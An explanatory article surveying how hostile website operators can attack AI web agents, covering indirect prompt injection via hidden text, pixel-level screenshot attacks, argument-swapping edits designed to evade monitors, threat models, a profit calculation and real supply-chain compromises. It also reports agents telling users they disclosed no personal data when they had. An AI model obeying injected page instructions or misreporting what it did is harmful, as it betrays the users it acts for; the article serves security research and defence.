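# Malicious website operators and AI web agents: how site owners can turn pages against users, and what defends against it

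## How a web agent reads a page and what the site's owner controls

A web agent is an AI system that reads web pages and acts on them for a user by clicking, typing, submitting forms and making payments. Its core is a large language model, usually one that accepts images as well as text. The software around the model, called the harness, gives it pages and tools and carries out the actions it chooses. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) groups web agents by where the browser runs. Claude for Chrome, from the AI company Anthropic, is an extension in the user's own browser. Browser Use, an open-source framework, controls a browser engine on the user's machine, while OpenAI's Operator ran its browser in the cloud. In all three, the model reads text written by strangers and then chooses the browser's next action.

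A site operator is anyone who controls a website's pages and server, whether the owner or a developer or contractor with the same access. Suppose a user tells an agent to buy one named kettle, for at most $40, from an online shop whose owner can edit every page. The user can check the outcome against the parcel and the card statement. The owner might want more money from the order or some of the user's data, and might make the hostile change during an ordinary update, long after customers have come to trust the shop.

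### From request to purchase

The agent works in a loop. The harness sends the model the user's request, standing instructions from the agent's developer (the system prompt) and some representation of the shop's front page. The model replies with one action, such as typing the kettle's name into the search box. The harness performs it, and the shop's server returns a page of results, which the harness passes to the model. After perhaps ten rounds, the agent has opened the product page, put the kettle in the basket, filled in an address and paid.

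Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WAInjectBench*, a benchmark for attack detectors, write one turn of the loop as a function:

> action at step t = f(observation at step t, user's request, system prompt, earlier actions)

Here f is the model, and the observation is whatever the harness passes on from the page. (Some frameworks leave out the earlier actions.) The user and the developer fix the request and the system prompt before the shopping starts, so the site influences the model through the observation, which the model receives anew at every step. If the operator alters one observation, the model may return a different action. That action leads to another page the operator chose, which becomes the next observation. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an attacker steers an agent to a user's profile page and gets it to replace the email address. The attacker then receives the verification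 codes and takes over the account.

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provides self-hosted test sites on which agents use ordinary browser actions. They can click, hover, type, press keys, scroll, manage tabs and go to an address. Each element on the page gets a number, so if the observation lists element 1582 as "Add to Cart", the model can answer with a click on 1582. The model chooses the element by its label, and on a shop's own page the operator wrote that label. The operator also wrote the server code that runs after the click, and the model never receives that code.

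### HTML, accessibility tree, screenshot, extracted text

Harnesses differ in how they present a page to the model. The fullest form is the HTML source, which the server sends and the browser uses to build a tree of elements called the Document Object Model (DOM). The source is also very wordy. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), an account of running an agent that the author's company sells, reports more than 100 lines of HTML for a single text box labelled "Total Weight (kg)".

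Browsers also keep an accessibility tree, a condensed version of the page for screen readers, which lists each element's role, label and state. The same text box takes only a few lines in the tree. But if a site's developers left a button without a label, the tree gives the model little information about what the button does. The tree also may not show which element is on top when a dialog covers part of the page, so the agent can click on something behind the dialog.

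A screenshot comes closest to what a person sees, and it has the opposite weaknesses. Vardanyan found in October 2025 that OpenAI's Atlas browser, which behaved like a screenshot-driven agent, repeatedly picked the wrong day in calendar widgets with cells 24 pixels wide. Some harnesses draw numbered boxes around everything clickable to help the model, but this fails on crowded pages, where the numbers overlap.

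The last form is extracted text, the words of the page without the layout. This is enough for a summary, but an agent that has to press buttons needs more. Liu and colleagues also list image captions. The harness runs a separate captioning model on each picture and passes the caption to the main model, so a product photograph can reach the agent as text.

*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) sorts several agents by the form of the page they mainly rely on. Operator and the computer-use agents of Anthropic and Google use screenshots, Browser Use parses HTML, and the web-surfing component of Microsoft's AutoGen uses the accessibility tree. Many systems mix these forms. The form affects both whether and when the model receives a piece of information. A screenshot agent has to scroll to find a button at the bottom of the page, whereas an HTML agent may have that button in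 its first observation.

### Text that reaches the model and no person

A browser does not display everything in a document. *PhantomLint* (2025), a paper on detecting hidden prompts, lists several ways to hide text: matching it to the background colour, shrinking it to a tiny or zero size, making it fully transparent, or placing it underneath an image. Many uses of hidden text are legitimate. For example, web designers add off-screen labels to tell blind visitors what a button does, so a harness that discarded all hidden text would lose useful information.

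An agent that reads HTML may receive all of it. The accessibility tree contains only part of the page, but it keeps off-screen labels because it is meant to serve people who cannot see the page. Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025) measured the effect of such text in *Machine-Readable Ads*, though they were not studying attacks. They cloned an Austrian newspaper's site and had a Browser Use agent take out subscriptions there, ten times with each of three models. When a banner's invitation to click appeared only in the image, the agent never clicked it. When the researchers added a line of off-screen text, which a human visitor would not have noticed, describing the banner as clickable, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash clicked it in all ten runs and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in nine.

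Ten runs per condition is a small sample, and the three models date from 2024 and early 2025. Operator, the only screenshot agent in the study, was not included in the hidden-text test. Newer models may well be less likely to act on such text, but whether it reaches them depends on the harness, not on how good the model is.

Attacks that hide instructions in a page are older than most web agents. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) tested one on the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read the page the user had open. Instructions that the user could not see still affected the model. Anthropic describes a similar attack by email, in which the agent processes white text that the recipient never notices.

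Screenshots close off this route but not the others. At least one current product uses them, and Anthropic tells users of its Chrome extension that Claude takes screenshots of the active tab to understand the page. In an attack called WebInject, which Liu and colleagues include in their benchmark, the site's owner changes the page's pixel values by amounts that people cannot perceive, and the resulting screenshot leads the model to take the action the attacker chose. This attack requires access to the model's internal parameters. An attacker can write plain visible text without that access, and it may work just as well when the user has delegated the shopping to avoid having to watch it.

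### Instructions and data in one stream

Greshake and colleagues named this kind of attack indirect prompt injection. The attacker, who never communicates with the AI system directly, places text in content the system will read and words it so that the system obeys it as an instruction. On the kettle page, this text would be a passage addressed to the shopping agent, and the attack works if the agent follows the passage's instructions instead of the user's.

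In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the two attacks to explain why a model may obey instructions planted in the text it reads. SQL is a language for querying databases, and for years attackers typed SQL commands into web forms and got databases to run them. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's input so that the database engine can never run the input as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives one run of text and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), whoever wrote the preceding ones. In his example, a candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve the application. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed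 the way SQL injection was, and that designers should limit what a confused model can do.

Developers try to partition the text a model reads by wrapping each piece in markers that give its role, such as system prompt, user message or tool output, and training the model to give each role a different authority. Web pages arrive as tool output, which the model should treat as information and never as commands. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activations, using identical passages inside different markers so that the classifiers could learn only what the markers contribute. The classifiers then assigned injected text to the role it imitated, and the real marker had little effect. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion of roles was lowest to 70%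 where it was highest.

Ye and colleagues distinguish between a model resisting an injection because it identifies the text as coming from a web page and resisting because the wording resembles attacks in its training data. The first kind of resistance carries over to new attacks, but the second may not. This matters when interpreting any test result because the two look the same from the outside.

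Shopping adds a difficulty because the agent has to follow some of the page's instructions. If it ignored "Choose a colour before adding to basket", for example, it could not complete the purchase. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats separating instructions from data as an open research problem that may not be solvable. A more selective policy would require identifying each new instruction in the data and deciding whether to follow it. On a shop's site, nearly all such instructions are first-party content, meaning the operator put them there, so honest and hostile instructions can come from the same source.

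### The operator and three weaker attackers

Liu and colleagues distinguish a site's owner, who can modify a page arbitrarily, down to its pixels, from a malicious user, who can only post content such as a forum comment or a product listing with pictures. They count someone who breaks into a site as an owner, since the intruder gains the same control. Syros and colleagues study malicious users, who can submit comments, form entries, profile pages and messages but cannot modify the application's code on the server. The table also includes a person who listens in on the network.

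| Attacker | What they can change | When | For which visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site operator | Every page, the server's code, prices, the checkout | At any moment, even between two steps of one visit | Everyone, or only those the operator picks |
| User who posts a comment | The text and images of their own post, profile or message | When they post or edit, if moderators let it stand | Whoever opens a page that shows the post |
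| Seller or advertiser on the site | Their own listing, or the advert in its slot | When the platform accepts a new version | Whoever opens the listing, or whoever the advert system selects |
| Network eavesdropper | Nothing on an encrypted connection; on an unencrypted one, someone who can also intercept traffic can rewrite pages | While the data is in transit | Only people whose traffic crosses that network |

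These distinctions are not always clear. If a shop loads an advertiser's or supplier's script directly into its pages, that script can rewrite the rest of the page, which gives whoever controls the script much of the operator's power over the page but none over the server. An eavesdropper on an encrypted connection can still use the timing and volume of traffic to infer which sites a person visits, as Kang and colleagues note in their review of earlier work.

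The operator can also watch how agents respond to a page, which a commenter cannot. The operator's server receives every request and everything the agent types, and a script on the page can report clicks, scrolling and mouse movements. Kang and colleagues used such a script to record agents on their own test site. The operator can therefore try different wordings on different visitors and keep whichever works.

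The operator does not control the model, the harness, the system prompt or the user's request. The same-origin policy, the browser rule that stops one website from reading or altering another's data, also prevents the shop's code from accessing the user's bank in another tab. The rule constrains code on pages, but an agent with access to both tabs can read from one and type into the other, as its user could. Syros and colleagues make the general point that an agent can do harm without breaking any browser control, by chaining together actions that are each allowed.

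### Attack success rate

Researchers mostly report results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of trials in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Each study defines success in its own way, which strongly affects the rates that Liu and colleagues collect. EIA, in which the site owner adds a page element that gets the agent to enter personal details, reaches up to 70%. Owner-made pop-ups reach 86%, with a click counted as success. WASP, which needs only a malicious user's posts, reaches up to 97.6%. WebInject reaches up to 99.9%, but it is a white-box attack, meaning that it uses access to the model's parameters. The other three are black-box attacks, which work from the model's behaviour alone.

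These results don't establish that a forum poster is a more effective attacker than a shop owner, because the tasks, agents and models differ, and "up to" marks the best result among several settings. Who the attacker is can also be unclear. Liu and colleagues' table attributes an attack called VPI to a malicious user, while their text attributes it to the site's owner. The slip is understandable, since VPI uses pop-ups, which require an owner's access, as well as messages and emails, which do not. The model receives similar text in either case, so anyone who finds an injection on the live web has to work out separately who put it there.

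An attack success rate (ASR) also doesn't measure how many agents encounter the attack. A site's operator can expose every agent that shops there, because they all go through the operator's pages. At an ASR of 1%, which would look like a strong defence in most benchmarks, a malicious shop that handles 1,000 agent orders a month can expect its attack to succeed on about ten of them.

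## Threat models of the hostile site owner and how an edit could pay

The attack scenario in *AdvAgent* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) relies on the routine changes developers make to websites. A malicious developer uses maintenance or an update to slip hostile changes into a page, "compromising user safety for financial gain". Unlike a scam site, the page already has users' trust when the developer makes the change.

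*EIA* (Liao, Mo and colleagues, 2024) had already described developers who add malicious content during routine updates for profit. The two papers share several authors. Both also consider an honest developer who unknowingly builds a site with a contaminated code library. They cite the backdoor in the Linux library XZ Utils as a real precedent for this case, but cite none for the malicious developer.

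### Changing one word of an action

Xu and colleagues write every action of an agent as three parts: an operation, an argument and an element of the page. To enter a stock on a trading site, the agent types (the operation) the word "Microsoft" (the argument) into the box for the stock's name (the element). The attacker leaves the operation and the element alone and changes only the argument:

> intended action = (type, "Microsoft", stock-name box)
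>
> attacked action = (type, "NVIDIA", stock-name box)

In the kettle example from the previous section, the agent would still type a product name into the shop's search box, but the name would be a different kettle's. The agent would take the same steps in the same order as on a page without the malicious edit, so a monitor that checks only for odd clicks or unexpected sites would not detect the attack.

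The edit must also leave the page looking the same. Let h be the page's HTML source and I(h) the picture that the browser draws from it. The attacker may replace h with a hostile version, h_adv, only if

> I(h_adv) = I(h)

Xu and colleagues satisfy this equation by putting their text in parts of the HTML that the browser does not display. They attack SeeAct, an agent framework that receives both a screenshot and the HTML, so the hidden text changes the agent's input without changing the screenshot. An attack that satisfies the equation cannot affect agents that receive only screenshots, because their whole input is I(h).

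The condition covers only the page before the agent acts. Once the agent has typed "NVIDIA", the word is on the screen and will presumably appear in the order confirmation. Even if an edit satisfies the equation exactly, the user may therefore still discover it when reading the confirmation.

Xu and colleagues add a requirement they call controllability. Once the attacker has found a text that works for NVIDIA, replacing the name with "Apple" should redirect the attack without further testing. A dishonest developer could then write the hostile text once and sell the spot for the name to one company after another. The developer has no access to the model's weights, but must run the agent beforehand and record which texts it obeys. Xu and colleagues list this offline preparation as a limitation of their method.

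### How much other studies let the owner do

Other researchers also assume an attacker who controls the page, but they differ on what the attacker knows and has to hide. *EnvInjection* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the *WebInject* paper, considers a malicious administrator or an intruder. This attacker searches for the pixel change that makes one chosen action most probable across a set of plausible user requests and monitors. No pixel value may change by more than a small bound. This condition is looser than Xu and colleagues' requirement of an identical picture, so the attack can target agents that read screenshots. Wang and colleagues assume the attacker has the model's parameters, which they defend as a worst case, and they point out that many models are open. A shop owner whose customers use closed commercial agents would not have those parameters.

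Liao and colleagues assume a less informed attacker, who does not know the user's request or the agent's earlier actions. They also require that the agent still complete the user's task, because a user whose order goes wrong may investigate and stop using the site. Xu and colleagues' attack cannot meet this requirement, because a user who asked for Microsoft ends up with NVIDIA.

*SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting injections in screenshots, assumes that both the website's owner and a seller who uploads pictures can refine their material by testing it on publicly available agents or on stand-ins for the target.

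| Study | Attacker with control of the page | Knowledge of the agent | What must stay unnoticed | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | Malicious developer, or the author of a contaminated library | No access to the model, the request or the earlier actions | The added element; the user's task must still finish | Personal details, or the user's full request |
| Xu and colleagues | The same two | No access to the weights, but answers from the agent in advance | Any change in the rendered page | A different argument in an otherwise normal action |
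| Wang and colleagues | Malicious administrator or intruder | The model's parameters | Pixel changes, kept under a small bound | Any chosen action, such as a click at one spot |
| Liu and colleagues | Owner, or an intruder with the owner's control | Either full access to the model or none, depending on the attack | Depends on the attack | Click fraud, malware downloads, disclosure of data |
| Du and colleagues | Website owner | Trials on public or stand-in agents | Obvious visual differences from the normal page | Clicks on malicious links, passwords, other unwanted actions |

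Du and colleagues' attacker seems closest to a real shop owner. Anyone can install an open-source agent or subscribe to a commercial one and test a page on it for as long as they like. The strictest threat models, such as the black-box setting in Liu and colleagues' benchmark, assume that the attacker does not know the user's request, but the owner of a kettle shop can be fairly sure that it concerns a kettle.

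### Who would profit

In *AdvAgent*, Xu and colleagues state the financial motive without modelling it, and their main example fits it poorly. If an agent buys one NVIDIA share instead of one Microsoft share, the developer of the trading site has no obvious gain. A broker would normally earn about the same on either order. A developer who already owned NVIDIA shares would not profit either, since a few small orders cannot move the price of such a large company's stock. The scheme could pay if the developer wanted to sell their own holding of a thinly traded stock, or if somebody paid them for each diverted order, but the paper covers neither case.

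The worked example may not even involve a purchase. The user asks the agent to create a portfolio called Tech Stocks and add Microsoft to it with a quantity of one. On many finance sites, people do this to track a holding, without buying anything. In the other illustrated example, the user asks for the side effects of Tylenol and the agent searches for those of aspirin. That could harm a patient, but it is hard to see who would pay for it. The examples show that an edit can change what an agent does, but not how a site owner would profit from it.

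The table lists five more plausible sources of profit. Some of the actions come from the studies, and the gains and losses are inferences from how online shops and advertising work.

| Motive | What the edit gets the agent to do | Who gains | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverted purchase | Order a dearer product, a rival product or a larger quantity | The shop, through its margin, or a seller who pays the developer | The difference in price, or the trouble of a return |
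| Commission | Follow a link with someone's referral code before buying | The holder of the code, who may be an employee acting alone | Often nothing, because the merchant pays |
| Click fraud | Click on adverts | The site that shows the adverts and earns money per click | Some time and running costs; the advertiser bears the main loss |
| Data harvesting | Enter or reveal more than the task needs | The operator, or a buyer of the data | Privacy, and sometimes money or an account |
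| Promotion | Post a favourable review or rating | The seller of the product | The good name of the account; other shoppers are misled |

Wang and colleagues list click fraud, redirecting users to adverts and starting malware downloads as possible aims. Liu and colleagues describe a precedent for the promotion row, an attack in which altered product images led an agent to post positive reviews.

An owner and a hired developer would choose different edits. An owner profits directly from a diverted purchase because the shop keeps the margin. A salaried developer gets none of that money and needs some way to take value out of the shop, such as a personal referral code or a copy of the customers' data. Liao and colleagues' design sends the captured details to an external website. A dishonest employee or library author would need that step, but an owner would not, since the owner's own server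 receives whatever the agent submits.

An owner who wants data may not have to edit anything. *SPILLage* (2026) examines how agents can disclose too much on unmodified live websites, with no outside attacker, through what they type or how they behave. *AgentTell* (2026) focuses on behaviour. If a registration page offers a separate route for members of one congregation and the agent takes it, the owner learns the user's religion, although the agent never typed it.

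The leakage in *AgentTell* varied with the kind of secret. Personal attributes, account settings and links to specific items scored between 72.8 and 95.6 on the study's leakage measure, while the identities of services where the user had an account scored between 2.6 and 13.9. Agents often avoided the revealing option when the page offered a general one. For example, in 88.1% of the sessions involving a health provider, they entered details by hand rather than choosing a route that would have identified the provider. But in 34.5% of the 4,663 sessions that leaked, the agent told the user that it had disclosed no personal or account information. This gives the user little reason to look further, which lowers the operator's risk of discovery.

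### A break-even calculation

Whether an edit pays depends on how often it works, how much each success brings in and what the operator stands to lose. All the figures in this calculation are invented for illustration. Let V be the number of agent visits a day, p the share of visits in which the attack succeeds, g the operator's gain per success, h the chance on any day that someone discovers the edit, and L the value the operator loses if that happens. The edit pays while

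> V · p · g > h · L

The left side is the expected gain per day and the right side is the expected loss. Suppose 1,000 agents visit the shop each day, each success earns the owner $5, the daily chance of discovery is 1%, and discovery would cost the owner $20,000. The expected loss is then 1% of $20,000, or $200 a day. To earn $200, the edit has to succeed in 40 of the 1,000 visits, so the owner breaks even when p is 4%. The edit's lifetime gives the same result. With a 1% daily chance of discovery, an edit lasts 100 days on average, and at $200 a day it earns the $20,000 that discovery would cost.

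| Invented case | V | g | h | L | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop above | 1,000 | $5 | 1% | $20,000 | 4% |
| The same shop, with a more lucrative edit | 1,000 | $50 | 1% | $20,000 | 0.4% |
| A contractor who risks only a small contract | 1,000 | $5 | 1% | $2,000 | 0.4% |
| A large retailer | 100,000 | $5 | 1% | $100 million | None (the edit loses money even at 100%) |
| A throwaway scam site | 20 | $5 | 20% | $10 | 2% |

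The contractor's threshold is a tenth of the owner's because most of the damage from discovery falls on the shop. A large retailer has too much to lose, but one of its contractors might not. For the scam site, L is almost zero, so an edit can be profitable at a low success rate even when discovery is likely within days. The site struggles to raise V because it has no regular customers and must attract agents through search results or adverts. The formula omits the cost of attracting them.

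*Web Agents Leak Sensitive Data on Simple Scalable Websites* presents a framework that can generate thousands of malicious test sites in hours. The sites get agents to give up data through simple page design, without injected instructions or hidden text. An operator who can build sites this quickly and at little cost can lose many of them and carry on with the rest.

A published attack success rate can't be used directly as p. Xu and colleagues report 97.5% against an agent running on the older model GPT-4V, but that figure counts single steps in tasks they selected for the attack. In a real shop, only some visits include anything to divert, the agent then has to obey the text, and the user may have to approve the order. If half of the visits are suitable, the agent obeys in 20% of those, and users approve 40% of the resulting orders, p is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4, or 4%. In this example, the agent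 has to resist the text four times out of five just to bring the shop down to break-even.

The calculation also treats h as fixed, although each victim is another person who might notice. Suppose instead that discovery comes only from victims, and that each successful attack has a small chance q of exposing the edit. Then h is roughly V · p · q. When this replaces h in the condition, V and p cancel:

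> g > q · L

If the shop gains $5 per victim and would lose $20,000 if exposed, the edit pays as long as fewer than one victim in 4,000 exposes it. Halving the agent's susceptibility would halve the shop's total gain and the number of people harmed, but the edit would still pay. Making it unprofitable would require raising the chance that victims notice, raising the penalty, or reducing the gain from each success.

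Real shops probably face both kinds of discovery. If inspections by colleagues or outside researchers still carry a fixed 1% daily chance of exposing the edit, and one victim in 10,000 also exposes it, each success carries an expected penalty of $2. That leaves $3 of the $5 gain and raises the break-even p from 4% to about 6.7%. The model's resistance matters again, because the shop needs enough successes to cover the expected penalty from inspections.

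The attacks that harm users least are therefore the hardest for users to deter. Someone whose agent ordered the wrong kettle finds out when the parcel arrives, but someone whose agent clicked on three adverts, or bought the right kettle through an employee's referral link, may never find out. In those cases q is close to zero, and the advertiser or merchant has to detect the fraud.

### The dispute over realism

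In the Meta benchmark paper *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) object to tests built around a hostile site owner. They argue that if an attacker controls the whole page, it is compromised much more deeply than a prompt injection suggests. Someone who controls the form on a shop's checkout page "need not hijack a web agent" to collect credit card numbers, because visitors type them in anyway. In the abstract of the published version, they criticise earlier tests for "giving the attacker too much power".

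The benchmark by Evtimov and colleagues uses copies of GitLab, a site for software projects, and of the forum Reddit. The attacker is an ordinary user of the site, who cannot change the layout or create pop-ups. Even this weaker attacker diverted agents in up to 86% of cases, though the agents completed the attacker's goal in at most 17%. Evtimov and colleagues call the assumption of an owner-level attacker "quite strong" and want researchers to test more restricted attackers as well as owner-level ones.

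The complaint about permissions does not apply when the attacker is the site's operator, who controls its pages. A threat model should not give a forum user the power to redraw Reddit, but a shop owner already has that power over the shop's own site. The remaining question is whether an owner gains anything from attacking the agent that ordinary dishonesty would not provide.

Evtimov and colleagues are right about names, addresses and card numbers that the agent has to enter anyway. Liao and colleagues concede in their appendix that a traditional attack can already steal what a visitor types into a form. They claim that their attack is new because it steals the user's full request, which an ordinary shopper never types into the page. In the kettle example, a shop that normally charges $32 could read the $40 limit in the request and show this customer a price of $39. But Liao and colleagues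 obtained the full request in at most 16% of attempts, compared with 70% for a single personal detail.

The benefit of attacking the agent is less clear-cut for diverted purchases. If an agent orders Microsoft shares, a dishonest broker could record an order for NVIDIA on its own server without any injection. The agent's log would still show an order for Microsoft, and the customer could use the mismatch as evidence. If the broker instead gets the agent to type "NVIDIA", the agent's log and the broker's records agree, and the broker can say that it filled the order it received. Attacking the agent therefore lets the operator deny responsibility, which matters most to a business that hopes to keep its customers.

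Some of the possible gains lie outside the site. In one demonstration in *Mind the Web* (2025), a user asked a Browser Use agent for a harmless summary. Instructions embedded in the content led the agent to open the computer's hosts file, a local list of network addresses, and submit its contents to the attacker's website. In another, the Do Browser agent exposed Facebook credentials. The paper's example of an injection is a comment submitted to a test site, so the attacker does not have to own the site. But an owner could plant the same text and gain access to data that a checkout form cannot collect.

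Evtimov and colleagues also point out that most commercial agents are closed and use lists of allowed or blocked sites, which makes an attacker with full control of a page, or full knowledge of the agent, less realistic. This is a good argument for discounting throwaway scam sites, which would not be on any list of approved shops and might soon be on a blocklist. The argument is much weaker for an edit made during site maintenance, because a company approves a shop based on how it looks at the time, and the developer in Xu and colleagues' scenario changes the page afterwards.

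## Case reports of sites and software that turned hostile in an update

The real cases closest to Xu and colleagues' malicious developer involve the software around websites: scripts, plugins, browser extensions and, in 2025, an email tool for AI agents. An update made this software hostile after people had installed or embedded it.

A trusted site or program can turn hostile in three ways: its owner becomes dishonest, its owner sells it to someone dishonest, or an honest developer builds it with someone else's code that is hostile or later becomes so. Most of the cases below began with a sale, which Xu and colleagues' two scenarios don't include.

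### The polyfill.io script

Polyfill is a JavaScript library that helps older browsers run modern websites. Many sites had each visitor's browser fetch the script from polyfill.io instead of hosting their own copy. *Polyfill supply chain attack hits 100K+ sites* (2024), a report by the e-commerce security company Sansec, lists the journal archive JSTOR and the World Economic Forum among the users.

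In February 2024 a little-known company, Funnull, bought the domain. The original author warned that the buyer could add code to a huge number of sites. Cloudflare (2024), whose network delivers pages for millions of websites, set up its own copy of the library as a precaution. Cloudflare's records show malicious scripts from 8 June. Sansec published its findings on 25 June, by which time the attack had run for at least 17 days.

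The polyfill.io server generated the script separately for each request, so different visitors could receive different code. Sansec decoded one version, which sent some phone users to a sports betting site, depending on the device and the hour. The code did nothing when it detected a site administrator. If the page ran visitor-counting software, the code waited before acting, presumably to avoid showing up in the statistics. Complaints on the project's GitHub page quickly disappeared.

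Cloudflare then began replacing the polyfill.io links in its customers' pages with links to its own copy of the script, and on 27 June the domain registrar Namecheap put polyfill.io on hold. Neither company estimated what visitors lost. The U.S. government later sanctioned Funnull. The Treasury's press release, *Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator*, describes how the company bought a code repository and altered it to redirect visitors to scam and gambling sites. The release also reports over $200 million in losses, but these came from investment scams that used Funnull's infrastructure, not from the script. It is unclear who was behind Funnull. According to SecurityWeek, the security firm Hudson Rock claims the company was a front for an operation that also involved North Korean hackers.

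The attack reached the affected sites' pages without their developers changing anything. Polyfill was clean when most of these developers chose it, unlike the contaminated library in Xu and colleagues' scenario, so even a careful check then would have found nothing.

### WordPress plugins with a false changelog

WordPress is software for running websites, and its plugins add features such as countdown timers or product sliders. In *Someone Bought 30 WordPress Plugins and Planted a Backdoor* (Anchor Hosting, 2026), Austin Ginder, who runs a hosting company, traces an attack carried out through such plugins.

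A team in India started the business around 2015 and built more than 30 free plugins. InfoQ's *Attacker Bought 30 WordPress Plugins on Flippa and Backdoored All of Them* (2026) reports that the plugins had 400,000 installations combined. By late 2024 revenue had fallen by 35–45%, and the team listed the business on Flippa, a public marketplace. A buyer with a background in search engine optimisation, cryptocurrency and gambling marketing bought it for a six-figure sum in early 2025.

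The buyer's first change to the code, on 8 August 2025, added a backdoor. The update's 191 new lines included code that let the buyer's server run commands on any site with the plugin. The public changelog described the update as a compatibility check for a new version of WordPress. The buyer left the backdoor unused for eight months.

On 5 and 6 April 2026 the server began sending malicious code, which altered a central configuration file on the affected sites. The sites then fetched spam links, redirects and fake pages from the attacker and showed them only to Googlebot, the program that reads pages for Google's search index, so owners who looked at their own sites saw nothing unusual.

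The WordPress.org plugin team closed all 31 of the buyer's plugins on 7 April and forced a repair update the next day. The update stopped the plugins from contacting the attacker but didn't restore the configuration file, so infected sites kept serving spam. InfoQ credits Ginder with discovering the attack, although his own account begins with a WordPress.org warning on a client's dashboard. He dated the damage from backups, in which the configuration file nearly tripled in size between 6 and 7 April. A shop's customers don't have such backups, though public archives keep old versions of some pages.

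Anchor Hosting also describes an earlier case, in which a buyer paid $15,000 in 2017 for Display Widgets, a plugin with 200,000 installations, and used it to insert spam for payday loans. The price was 7.5 cents per installation. The break-even formula in the previous section leaves out the cost of gaining control, which was small here. With the invented gain of $5 per success, the buyer would recover the price after 3,000 successes, or one for every 67 sites.

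ThaiCERT's *Backdoor Discovered in Quick Page/Post Redirect Plugin* (2026), an alert from Thailand's computer emergency response team, describes a backdoor in a WordPress plugin installed on more than 70,000 websites. Two versions of the plugin contained a hidden update mechanism that fetched code from an outside domain, bypassing WordPress.org. The backdoor dated from 2020, but Anchor Hosting reported it only in 2026, after alerts on 12 of the sites it managed.

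### Browser extensions that changed hands

Many browser extensions can read and alter every page their user opens. If a web agent works in the same browser, such an extension could presumably change what the agent reads on any site without the site operator's involvement.

The Great Suspender, a Chrome extension with about two million users, saved memory by suspending inactive tabs. McConnell, one of the users who investigated the extension, describes what happened to it in *Malware in open-source web extensions* (2021). In June 2020 its creator transferred it to an unidentified new maintainer and mentioned a purchase in the announcement. In October the maintainer released a version that didn't match the public source code and loaded a script from an unrelated domain.

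When the investigators requested the script directly, the server sent them a harmless analytics program. They suspected advertising fraud or login theft, but couldn't confirm either. Google removed the extension on 4 February 2021, about four months after the hostile release and a month after news outlets reported the problem. The removal also closed users' suspended tabs, which many had difficulty recovering.

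McConnell partly blames the delay on how users reacted. Those who discovered the problem complained, perhaps reported it to Google, switched to a safe copy and left the discussion. In the previous section's calculation, q is the chance that a victim exposes an edit. Judging by the Great Suspender case, q can be much lower than the chance that a victim notices a problem, because many people who notice leave.

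The Hacker News (2026) reports a smaller, faster case. The developer of QuickLens, an image-search extension, offered it for sale two days after publishing it in October 2025. The extension had 7,000 users and a "Featured" badge from the Chrome Web Store. Its listed owner changed on 1 February 2026, and the hostile update followed on 17 February. The extension still worked as before, but it also removed security headers, the instructions websites send to browsers to limit what scripts can do. Every five minutes, it checked an outside server for new code to run on the pages its users opened.

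John Tuckner of the security firm Annex Security pointed out that this code never appeared in the extension's source files. According to CyberScoop, he had also shown how cheaply someone could take over an extension by buying one for $50, paying a $5 transfer fee and repurposing it to redirect traffic.

### An email tool for AI agents

The postmark-mcp package is the closest example here of an owner turning hostile without a sale. It was an MCP server, a program that gives an AI system extra tools through the Model Context Protocol standard. Developers could download it from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, to let their AI assistants send email through the Postmark service.

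Koi, the security company that exposed the package, found that the first 15 versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address at a domain linked to the developer. The tool still reported only that the email had been sent, so the assistant had no sign of the extra recipient.

Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates the first version of postmark-mcp to 15 September 2025 and the last to 17 September, and reports that the package was gone from npm by 25 September. The clean versions therefore covered about two days. That doesn't fit Koi's account, which portrays the author as a developer with a real reputation who built up users' trust and then betrayed it, and warns that such a tool can be legitimate "for months". Postmark calls the package an impersonation and had never published an official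 version on npm. Much of the trust probably came from Postmark's name, and the author may have planned the theft from the start.

It is also unclear how much mail the author obtained. Koi, which sells protection against such packages, estimates that 300 organisations were sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day through the tool. It assumes that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and calls the result a guess. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives a total of just over 1,643 downloads. When Koi contacted the author, he deleted the package from npm, but copies already installed kept sending him users' mail.

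### Delays and reviews

| Case | New owner | Hostile change | Shut down | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Great Suspender | June 2020 | October 2020 | 4 February 2021 | About 2 million users |
| polyfill.io | February 2024 | By 8 June 2024 | 27 June 2024 | Over 100,000 sites |
| WordPress plugins | Early 2025 | Backdoor in August 2025, spam in April 2026 | 7 April 2026, though spam continued on infected sites | 400,000 installations |
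| postmark-mcp | None | 17 September 2025 | By 25 September 2025, except for installed copies | About 1,600 downloads |
| QuickLens | 1 February 2026 | 17 February 2026 | By March 2026 | 7,000 users |

A review at the time of sale would have caught none of the four buyers. Extra scrutiny for a month after the sale would have covered only the QuickLens update. Anchor Hosting complains that WordPress.org doesn't review changes of ownership or notify users of them. Such a notice would help, but the WordPress buyer waited months before adding the backdoor and another eight months before using it.

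Checking every new version would work better for some of these products than for others. The WordPress backdoor and the line that copied emails were both in the released code, where a reviewer could have found them. With polyfill.io, QuickLens and The Great Suspender, the harmful part came from a server while the software was running. An online shop's server can likewise produce a new page for each request, so there may be no fixed version to review. Whoever approves a shop for use by agents may therefore have less to inspect than an extension store does.

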